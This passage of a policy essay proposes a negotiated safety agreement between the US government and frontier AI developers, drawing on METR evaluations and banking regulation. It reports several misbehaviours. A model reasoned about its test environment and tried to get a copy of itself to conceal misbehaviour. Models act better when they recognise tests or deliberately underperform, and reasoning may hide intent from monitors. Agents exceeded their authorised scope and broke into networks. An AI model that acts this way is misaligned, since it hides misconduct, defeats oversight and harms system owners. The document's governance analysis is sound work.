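METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Each way of treating cheating also measures something different. Someone worried about what the model could do if it ignored the rules might reasonably count cheating as success, while a customer who wants honest work would not. An agreement with a 24-hour limit would have to specify the treatment in advance, or the developer and the government would each pick the one that suited them.

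METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors, and based this on the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI. That conclusion was probably sensible, but the company being assessed had supplied part of the evidence.

METR has since added much longer tasks and open-ended ones that need judgement. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff thought useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The new tasks should extend the range of the measure, but people have to mark the open-ended ones, which takes time and leaves room for disagreement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say the capabilities they test are getting harder to measure.

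When test results become ambiguous, developers rely more on their own judgement to decide whether they have reached their thresholds. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February assessment of the risk from automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, though the conclusion may still have been right. The company had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, but the survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. Staff surveys can also overstate a model's effect. In October, Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that its latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

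### Models that recognise a test

Unlike shop prices, which don't usually change when a statistician records them, a model's behaviour may change because the model detects that someone is testing it. Researchers call this detection evaluation awareness. The signs of a test could be an artificial task, an unusually empty computer or a file that looks planted. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

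When a model can recognise tests, its measured failure rate can be far lower than its real one. For example, a model might leave its authorised scope in 2% of real tasks but recognise 80% of tests and behave perfectly in those. Testers would measure a rate of 0.4%, which is below a limit of 1%. If its successor had the same real rate but recognised 95% of tests, they would measure 0.1%, and the developer could report a fourfold improvement although customers saw none.

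Capability tests can suffer from the same problem. Some models can deliberately do badly on evaluations they recognise, as Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, which would make them seem further from a capability threshold than they are. Under the European carmakers' agreement, official test results also drifted away from results on the road, but there the manufacturers were responding to the test. When a model responds to the test, its developer may not know that the results are wrong.

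Testers can make their tasks look more like ordinary work, or check a sample of real use. They can also read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer, but this works only while the reasoning is a fairly accurate record. METR therefore approved of OpenAI's decision not to train models based on what their chains of thought contain, since a model penalized for writing down a bad intention might learn to leave it out. But METR thought that a test shortly before release could not show whether a model was getting better at evading monitoring. To find that out, an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, not only a copy of the finished model.

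### How fast a target ages

METR's original chart showed the length of task that leading models could complete doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America. At that rate, if leading models could do one-hour tasks when the parties signed an agreement, they could do eight-hour tasks a year later. After five years, or 15 doublings, they could do tasks that take a person 32,768 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work.

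The last figure can't be taken literally, because no one can time a person on a 16-year software task. Growth may also be slower. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and METR (2026) later estimated it at 196 days for the full series.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | In two years | In five years |
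|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | 32,768 times |
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 13 times | About 640 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 4 times | 32 times |
| 2 years | 1.4 times | 2 times | 5.7 times |

Small errors in the doubling time also matter more over longer periods. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which is good for this field. Yet a 10% error either way on a four-month doubling time gives 13,000- to 104,000-fold growth over five years, compared with 7- to 10-fold over one year. Negotiators could plan for the one-year range but not the five-year range.

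With a renegotiation trigger, the parties don't have to predict how fast models will improve. If an agreement reopens once models can do tasks eight times as long as they could at signing, it reopens after a year at the fastest rate in the table, after about 19 months at the 196-day rate, and after three years if the length doubles annually. A fixed five-year cycle would be too slow in all of these cases. But a trigger depends on a test that still works when models reach the chosen level, and METR's test stopped working reliably at task lengths of 16 hours. A short fixed term is therefore a useful backstop, since the parties would meet even if the trigger failed.

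There is some evidence that growth is slower in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He points to OpenAI's data on its own research, where the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. OpenAI's figures also show that agents' success at two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, so progress continued. Four months of one company's data is too little to settle the question.

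If growth slowed, longer terms would become reasonable. The doubling time would have to rise to 20 months for horizons to grow only eightfold over a five-year agreement, as they now do in a year. Tests would then stay useful for longer, and developers and governments could build up the kind of record that helped Canada keep its target through 2022. The calculation is specific to software. METR has found that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between fields, so an objective for biological weapons might become outdated at a different rate. The ability to complete longer tasks also does not translate directly into greater harm.

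### Whether overseers can judge the result

Even a good measure is of limited use if only the developer can interpret it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar mental ability. Central banks fit this assumption well enough. They know more about monetary policy than legislators do, but legislators with staff economists can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and eventually replace him or her.

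Overseers of central banks can also lose one of these checks and keep the others. A bank that explains its decisions poorly may still face hard questions at a hearing, and a governor who answers them smoothly may still lose the job after years of high inflation. Rost argues that all the checks fail together when the gap in ability is large, because each depends on overseers judging results for themselves. If legislators can't tell whether a safeguard works, documents about it won't help them much, they can't tell a good answer from an evasive one, and they have no sound basis for a penalty.

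Rost's argument is mainly about a future AI system that governs people and is far more capable than any human institution. It applies only partly to a safety agreement, which would govern a company run by people, because a government can hire engineers who understand what those people do. Rost also extends the argument to the oversight of today's language models, since outsiders can inspect what a model writes but cannot fully trace how the model produced it.

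For today's models, the problem may still be mostly a lack of tools. Rost distinguishes opacity, where people lack the means to see a system's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they could not follow the reasoning even if they saw all of it. Better research could fix opacity. Rost therefore says the failure of accountability depends on current technical limits, but adds that the joint failure of the checks may be harder to fix.

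A developer's own staff might also struggle to judge the results if AI systems did most of the research, and officials who had hired similar engineers would do no better. METR found that people at Anthropic still led the research, with AI's help, in October 2026, but it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

One reply to Rost is that officials need less technical understanding when they can rely on process duties and independent evaluators. A minister can check whether an incident report arrived within five days without knowing how the model works, and can leave the technical questions to an evaluator, as a court does with an expert witness. But a report that arrives on time may still be wrong, so the strength of this reply depends mostly on the evaluator.

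METR's work inside Anthropic is a good test, because few evaluators have had as much access. It had data on how the company trains its models, results for unreleased models and interviews with staff. However, Anthropic had the right to redact private information, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic was reasonably concerned that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but the public had to rely on its judgement, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

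OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reported that it had not changed any conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked those that depended on private information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An earlier pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, went better. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and raw chains of thought. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

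The reply to Rost therefore holds only if the evaluator can publish its findings and its methods work. Several evaluators could all be wrong if they used the same tests and those tests had stopped working at 16 hours. Officials could check evaluators without matching their expertise, for example by planting a known fault in a model and seeing who finds it. That would show which evaluators could find faults people already understood, but not whether they could find faults nobody had thought of.

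### Buffers and stress tests from banking

Bank supervisors also have to judge complicated companies that know more than they do. After the 2008 financial crisis, they required banks to hold more capital against riskier assets and tested whether banks could survive a bad recession. Mehta's July 2026 proposal adapts these rules to the models that developers use internally, often before anyone else sees them. Developers with riskier models would need larger safety buffers instead of more capital. These buffers could include more testing, independent audits or tighter limits on network access.

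Three scores would determine the size of the buffer. The first estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1. A model with 100 units of compute, autonomy of 0.5 and reach of 0.2 scores 10. If the developer connects it to many more systems and its reach rises to 0.8, the score rises to 40 without any change to the model. Including reach is an advantage over most capability thresholds, because the danger depends on which systems a model can access as well as on what it can do.

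The second score counts hours of expert attack testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with full access to a model's internals counts as one hour, and an hour through the ordinary public interface counts as a fifth of an hour. A thousand hours through the public interface would therefore count as 200, less than 300 hours with full access by equally independent testers. The third score measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure, and it could be too high if the model detects that it is being tested.

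The first score is flawed as a basis for a fixed objective because Mehta defines autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. If a model has an autonomy of 0.8 and a rival then releases one that is twice as autonomous as the previous leader, the first model's autonomy falls to 0.4 and its score halves, although it is as dangerous as before. A relative score is acceptable for deciding which models need the most attention, but a fixed objective needs a constant scale, just as an inflation target needs a price index that isn't rescaled whenever prices rise.

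Mehta also borrows a rule that makes banks hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast. Developers' buffers would grow when capabilities surged across the industry and shrink in calmer periods. An industry-wide index would prompt officials to decide whether to change the buffers. They would have to respond to the index publicly but could decide not to follow it. Because the index covers the whole industry, a developer would lose less by reporting its own good results than it would under a target based only on those results. The case for shrinking the buffers is less clear, since a dangerous ability doesn't go away when progress slows. Mehta wants them to shrink partly because rules that sometimes relax are more likely to survive politically.

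The proposal allows for the risk that developers will game the measure. Banks may use their own models to estimate risk, and they have chosen favourable assumptions. Supervisors responded with a floor, so if the standard method gives a bank £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, its own method cannot bring the figure below £72.5 billion. A developer could similarly publish its own score beside one calculated from standard tables. If its own method gave 40 and the tables gave 100, the difference would be public, and its score would count as 72.5 under a floor like the banks'.

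Mehta proposes reviewing the reporting rules at least once a year, and revising them sooner in an emergency, to keep the measures current. This fits the ageing calculation much better than a five-year cycle. But AI supervisors would have fewer checks and remedies than bank supervisors do. An auditor can check a bank's balance sheet because assets must equal liabilities plus capital, and no such identity exists for AI. Investors also reprice a troubled bank every day. A central bank can lend to that bank in a panic, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for a dangerous model that has already spread.

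Mehta accepts that ratios and tiers could therefore give false assurance, and proposes testing them first in a voluntary pilot. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear whether the scores would have given any warning of the summer's break-ins. Developers could find out by calculating the scores for the models involved.

Mehta's proposed exercises, which resemble stress tests, may be easier to use. Officials would stage an incident, such as an insider stealing a model or an attack on the software used to train it, and measure how long the developer took to assess the problem and contain it. A developer could prepare for a drill it knew about, so officials would have to keep the date secret. But the hours between an alarm and a fix can be compared from year to year, and a legislator can count them without understanding the model.

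## A draft agreement, clause by clause

The hypothetical agreement below is between the United States and five developers for 2028. It limits how often AI agents act outside their authorised scope. An objective for biological weapons would need different tests and a separate agreement. Most of the clauses are based on arrangements that governments have already tried, or are meant to fix a fault in one.

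### The clauses

> Clause 1. The Secretary of Commerce signs for the United States under an enabling act of Congress, and each developer signs for itself. The agreement takes effect once four developers have signed.

New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 gave the country's finance minister similar authority to agree targets. The draft requires a minimum number of signatures because, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue in *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a limit that binds only the first company to accept it puts that company at a disadvantage. They suggest that the limit take effect only once enough developers have signed, much as a treaty takes effect once enough countries have ratified it.

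The draft leaves the limit to bargaining, rather than having Congress write it into the enabling act, because the limit will probably need to change every year and a statute like New York's RAISE Act takes longer than that. The draft still depends heavily on Congress, since clause 9 would have no legal backing without the act.

> Clause 2. A developer's agents must not leave their authorised scope in more than 1% of test runs, or break into anyone else's system in any test run. This applies to models used internally as well as released ones.

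New Zealand's first inflation target also set a number and a date to reach it by. The 1% limit may look far too generous, since a developer whose agents carry out ten million tasks a day could meet it while its agents overstepped 100,000 times a day. Whether it is too generous depends on the rates developers achieve now, which baseline tests before the talks would show. The separate ban on break-ins covers the worst cases, but even 10,000 tests without a break-in would only show that the true rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000.

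> Clause 3. An evaluator appointed by the Secretary and funded by a levy on all the developers runs 10,000 tests on each developer's most capable model every quarter and checks a random sample of its real logs. A developer meets the 1% limit if it records 81 failures or fewer.

The limit is set at 81 failures, rather than 100, so that a developer is unlikely to pass by luck. Agents that overstep in exactly 1% of runs would average 100 failures in 10,000 tests, but would record 81 or fewer about 3% of the time. Large tests are also fairer to careful developers. With only 1,000 tests, the same standard would allow four failures, and a developer whose agents overstep in 0.5% of runs would fail more often than not.

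The evaluator measures performance against the objective, much as statistics offices measure inflation for inflation targets. The levy funds the evaluator, so a developer cannot cut off its examiner's pay. A serious difficulty is that models may recognise tests and behave better in them. As a check, the evaluator can compare the rate in tests with the rate in the logs and report the higher one. But some customers will refuse to share their logs, so the sample will leave out some of the most sensitive work.

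> Clause 4. The agreement runs from 1 January to 31 December 2028. If the parties have not signed a new one by then, the limit continues for 90 days, after which the default rules in the enabling act apply.

Canada's inflation agreements also have a fixed end date, but their five-year term would probably be too long for AI, judging by METR's figures. Yearly talks make the ratchet effect worse, but basing the next limit on the median result of all five developers would help, because one company's good result would then move the limit very little.

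> Clause 5. The parties must renegotiate within 30 days if the evaluator finds that a developer's model, or a freely downloadable one, can break into a well-defended company's network without human help. During the talks, the developer may not release its model or give more staff access to it.

The 30 days come from New Zealand's Policy Targets Agreement. The main weakness is that the evaluator may find the ability late. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from their agents in May 2026, but that nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. The evaluator should therefore test models at fixed points during training, although an ability could still appear between two tests.

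> Clause 6. When the evaluator changes its tests, it runs the old and new ones on the same models and rescales the limit by the average difference. Rivals' releases, lost sales and shortages of staff or chips do not excuse a miss.

New Zealand allowed for changes in sales tax but not for wage rises, and this clause makes the same distinction. If the five developers average 0.6% on the old tests and 0.9% on the new ones, the limit rises from 1% to 1.5%. A developer whose models do unusually badly on the new tests should not get a further increase, because the results may reflect a real fault in those models.

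> Clause 7. The parties publish the agreement and all test results. They also publish each side's written proposals within a week of any talks ending. The Secretary may withhold technical details for up to 90 days if they would help attackers, but must announce at once that she is doing so.

New Zealand lets its finance minister delay publishing some currency orders on similar grounds. Negotiators may compromise less if they know the public will see their offers, so the clause keeps the talks private. Legislators still need to see the final proposals because they may have to choose between them.

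> Clause 8. A developer that misses the limit must publish a letter from its chief executive within 14 days. The letter must name the person who approved the model for use, describe any warnings that person received, and give the date by which the developer will meet the limit.

The governor of the Bank of England writes a similar letter when inflation misses its target. Naming a person could encourage staff to make whatever decision is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his patients' death rate low by refusing the very sick. They would judge the decision by whether the person disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing. They would also keep the critics' names out of the public record.

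> Clause 9. A developer that fails to meet the limit for two consecutive quarters, or that has no agreement, is subject to the default rules. It then needs government approval for each release and can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

Britain's statutory levy on medicines is a fallback of this kind, and the 3% figure comes from the EU's AI Act. A government that relies on a developer's models may be reluctant to fine it. The approval rule is stronger here because if officials do nothing, the developer cannot release the model. But the rule also gives officials a lot of power over a company they dislike, so they should have to give reasons a court can review.

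> Clause 10. The Secretary may tighten the limit for any class of models for 28 days by publishing an order that states specific terms and reasons. Extending the order requires an act of Congress, on which each chamber must vote within 21 days. Loosening the limit during its term also requires an act of Congress, even if every developer agrees.

The 28 days come from the Bank of England Act and the "specific terms" from Canada's directive. The clause is stricter about loosening an objective than tightening it because the effects of loosening may be irreversible. No agreement can force Congress to vote on time. Congress has set itself deadlines for voting on trade agreements, but in 2008 the House set aside the timetable for the agreement with Colombia.

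> Clause 11. Any developer above a size set in the enabling act may join on the same terms. A developer may leave with 60 days' notice, but the limit still applies to models it released under the agreement.

Companies can also choose whether to join Britain's medicines scheme. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a contract binds a company least when stopping would mean losing years of work, since the company can withdraw or move the work abroad. The notice period is longer than the 30 days of talks, and a company that leaves comes under the default rules. Neither provision would stop a developer from moving its research to another country.

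### An invented year

Suppose that all five developers have signed. One of them, here called Larch, has a new model.

| Date in 2028 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 April | The evaluator reports that Larch's model can break into a well-defended network, and talks begin |
| 12 May | The talks fail, and the Secretary orders a limit of 0.2% for models with this ability |
| 24 May | The House passes a bill to keep the 0.2% limit |
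| 2 June | The Senate passes a different version |
| 9 June | The Secretary's order lapses |
| 12 June | Larch releases the model to paying customers |
| 20 June | The president signs the final law |

The first month goes well. An outside body finds the ability before release, everyone knows the deadline, and Larch keeps the model to its existing staff. In the talks, Larch offers a limit of 0.5%, which its agents already meet, and the government wants 0.2%. The other four developers support the government, but their support is weak evidence that 0.2% is the right number. They have no model with this ability, so the stricter limit doesn't restrict them yet and delays a rival.

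The Secretary's order gives both sides a reason to compromise, but only for 28 days. If failed talks had put everyone under the default rules, the government could have got those rules by rejecting every offer. Larch could have got what it wanted in the same way if the old limit had stayed in force.

The draft fails on 9 June, when both chambers have voted on time but on different texts, and the limit returns to 1% for 11 days. Larch breaks no rule by releasing the model. Because Larch runs the model on its own servers, the new law can still require it to restrict access. If it had published the weights on 12 June, anyone could have kept a copy, and the law would have come too late to restrict access.

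The agreement could close this gap by extending the standstill until Congress finishes, but only for publishing weights, the one step that nobody can reverse. Extending it for every release would be worse, because a government could then block a release for months by stalling.

In August a foreign laboratory publishes a free model with the same ability. The Secretary and all five developers want to loosen the limit so that hospitals can use Larch's model to find flaws in their own systems. Clause 10 requires an act of Congress for that, and Congress is away until September. The hospitals have to wait even though attackers can already download the foreign model. An exception for named defenders would help, though companies would soon lobby to be on the list.

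### Rival designs

A safety office inside the company could start work without any new law, and its staff would see a model long before an outside evaluator did. Caputo would insulate the office from the chief executive, but OpenAI's history shows how fragile this protection can be. Its nonprofit board used its power to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but within days he was back and the board was being replaced. By Caputo's account, almost half of the company's safety researchers have left since then. Anthropic has a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company and whose power over it grows with time. Such an office would fit well with the draft, because clause 8 relies on somebody inside the company daring to give a warning.

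An industry body under a public supervisor could update its rules faster than five developers and a government could renegotiate an agreement. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) models such a body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. FINRA's minor rule changes take effect on publication, and the Securities and Exchange Commission then has 60 days to reverse them. The draft could use this procedure for changes to tests.

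Membership of Thomas's body would be compulsory, and fees from developers would let it pay market wages. But it might have only a dozen members, each with a seat on the board, so a few companies could dominate it. Thomas proposes the Frontier Model Forum for the role. The White House Accord's signatories agreed in December 2026 to coordinate their work through the Forum, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*.

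Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, keep the objective in public hands. A government sets the result, such as an accident rate, and companies must buy supervision from one of several licensed private regulators. These compete on cost and efficiency, and lose their licences if they don't deliver the result. This gives them a reason to invest in better monitoring tools, which a single evaluator on a levy lacks. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a regulator would supervise.)

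Hadfield and Clark accept that the market for private regulators fails if there are too few companies to regulate. With five developers, a regulator might get half its income from one client and would find it hard to be strict. Thomas adds that the government would have to run its own tests to know whether the regulators' results were valid, which would duplicate their work.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers who choose certification by a licensed private body be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. If a developer faces a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion judgment for misuse, the protection is worth about $100 million a year, so the developer should accept safety measures that cost less than that. If the government revokes the private body's licence for negligence,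 every developer that body certified loses the protection, which gives careful developers a reason to avoid a lax certifier.

The protection ends if the developer was reckless, and it does not cover a model that escapes from the company's own systems. These limits suit the draft well, because a developer would remain liable for break-ins like those of summer 2026. The protection would also give the developer something in return for accepting a target, as contract theory assumes. The drawback is that victims of misuse could no longer sue the developer.

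Direct statutory duties reach even developers that would never sign an agreement. Schuett and colleagues would start with principles, and assume that developers can cope with the resulting uncertainty. A yearly numerical limit would leave less uncertainty but would let companies bargain over the limit. The draft needs statutory duties anyway as its fallback, so its drafters have to decide how much to put in the statute. Congress could reasonably fix the default rules, the evaluator's powers and the ban on break-ins, and leave the percentage to the agreement.

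### Capture

A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it is meant to control. The draft is more vulnerable to capture than a statute, because the limit on developers needs their agreement every year. Developers know more than the officials they negotiate with, and some of those officials will later want to work for them.

Before the talks, the government could reduce the first problem by publishing its own proposed limit and the evaluator's estimate of each developer's current performance. Everyone could then see that a proposal was weak if every company already met it, which would help avoid a repeat of England's Responsibility Deal.

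Conflicts of interest among the evaluator's staff are harder to prevent, because many people who can test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Ball suggests requiring staff to sell their shares in these companies, keeping recent industry employees off the board and capping the proportion of staff from industry. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add a waiting period before staff can move to a developer. Strict versions of these rules would leave too few qualified people, so the evaluator would have to accept some conflicts of interest and publish them.

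Capture can also mean doing nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the Swiss bank supervisor worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Under the draft, a Secretary close to the industry cannot prevent talks once the evaluator has reported a dangerous ability, but she can appoint a weak evaluator. Senate confirmation and a fixed term would help, but they did not protect the FTC commissioners President Trump fired.

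### Antitrust law and companies that refuse

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including most agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a joint pause could be condemned outright too. Safety may not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A developer that lost such a case could owe three times the plaintiff's losses.

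Felstead thinks it is safer for each developer to contract separately with a common auditor, but one company's failed test could still hold back another's product. Clause 5 has this effect because Larch's model reopens the limit for all five companies. The terms that make a pause work, such as verification and penalties, are also evidence that competitors made an agreement.

Felstead argues that a statute would largely remove the problem because complying with a legal duty is not a conspiracy. The enabling act would therefore have to make the agreed limit legally binding. If it only allowed developers to agree on a limit, they might still need an exemption.

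Developers have asked for much more, approaching Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies fear a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

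Kanter's point is convincing when it is applied to sharing news of a software flaw. A 2014 policy statement by the FTC and the Justice Department already reassures companies about that, but Mondaq notes that it does not necessarily cover the pace of development or the timing of releases. Developers can ask either agency for advice on a particular plan, but Just Security reports that the answer often takes months, which would be too late for talks that last 30 days.

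The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would let developers agree to delay a model if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. They would not have to wait for approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that safety was essentially their only purpose. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

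The burden of proof is a sensible protection against collusion, but the bill would keep the notices from the public, so customers might never learn that rivals had agreed to hold back a product. The draft's publication rule would be better for the bill, with a short delay for technical details.

Antitrust relief does nothing about a company that refuses to join. Suppose the evaluator's checks delay each release by four weeks, and a new model earns $100 million a week. Signing then costs a developer $400 million per model, while an outsider avoids that loss and may also win some of its rivals' customers. The default rules have to cost the outsider more than it gains by not signing. A fixed fine of $50 million would be too small, but a fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion.

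This works for companies that sell in the United States, but not for a foreign laboratory that gives its model away, because such a laboratory has no American sales to lose. Clause 5 at least requires the parties to respond when such a model appears, but they can only change their own limits. If free models stay close to the frontier, the agreement will do little more than provide time to repair software.

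### Shareholders

Directors who delay a profitable model may worry that shareholders will sue them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists directors' legal duties to the company and its shareholders among the risks of agreeing to slow development.

The risk looks manageable in Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies. Courts there rarely overrule directors who made an informed decision in good faith and had no personal interest in it. Directors can argue that a serious accident would bring lawsuits and drive away customers. Anthropic's directors have even more discretion because the company is a public benefit corporation, so they must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose.

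The enabling act would strengthen the directors' position, since directors may not break the law for profit. Signing could also be cheaper. If the agreement cost a developer $300 million a year and the default rules cost $500 million, a shareholder would have more reason to complain if the developer refused to sign than if it signed.

Investor pressure is probably a bigger obstacle than the law. Directors can lose their jobs for accepting a delay, even when doing so is lawful, and a developer that has ordered years of computing power needs revenue to pay for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026.

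Some shareholders would nevertheless gain from stricter limits. Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of a developer and 1% of every other large company. A safety measure that costs the developer $500 million costs the fund $5 million. If the measure saves the other companies $2 billion in expected damage from cyberattacks, the fund gains $20 million. A founder whose wealth is nearly all in the developer gets almost none of that gain, and at some developers the founder controls the votes.

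### What each party can do alone

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe publication, contract and law as three steps towards control over AI developers, and argue that a company can start publishing without waiting for anyone. It can publish who has the power to stop a release, and keep a record of who made each major decision. It can also publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If building time fell from 120 days to 80 while checking time rose from 45 to 60, the public would see that the checkers were falling behind, but could not tell from these figures whether the checks were any good.

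Other parties can act alone too. A government can refuse to buy from a supplier that won't say who can stop its models, and a legislature can attach the same condition to military budgets. Investors can vote against directors who don't answer that question. A hospital or bank can ask it before signing a contract, and can name a staff member who can overrule the model. Developers of freely downloadable models can publish the same records, but once the weights are public, there is no company where a supervisor could be placed.

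Rosenbacke and colleagues expect the developer with the best answers to sell more, because its customers will be able to defend their own decisions. They admit that this depends on customers asking for those answers. They offer no test of it, and three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. Publication is still worth trying because a developer can do it with little effort and without slowing down. If the five developers published their figures under the same definitions during 2027, the negotiators would also have a baseline before choosing the first limit.
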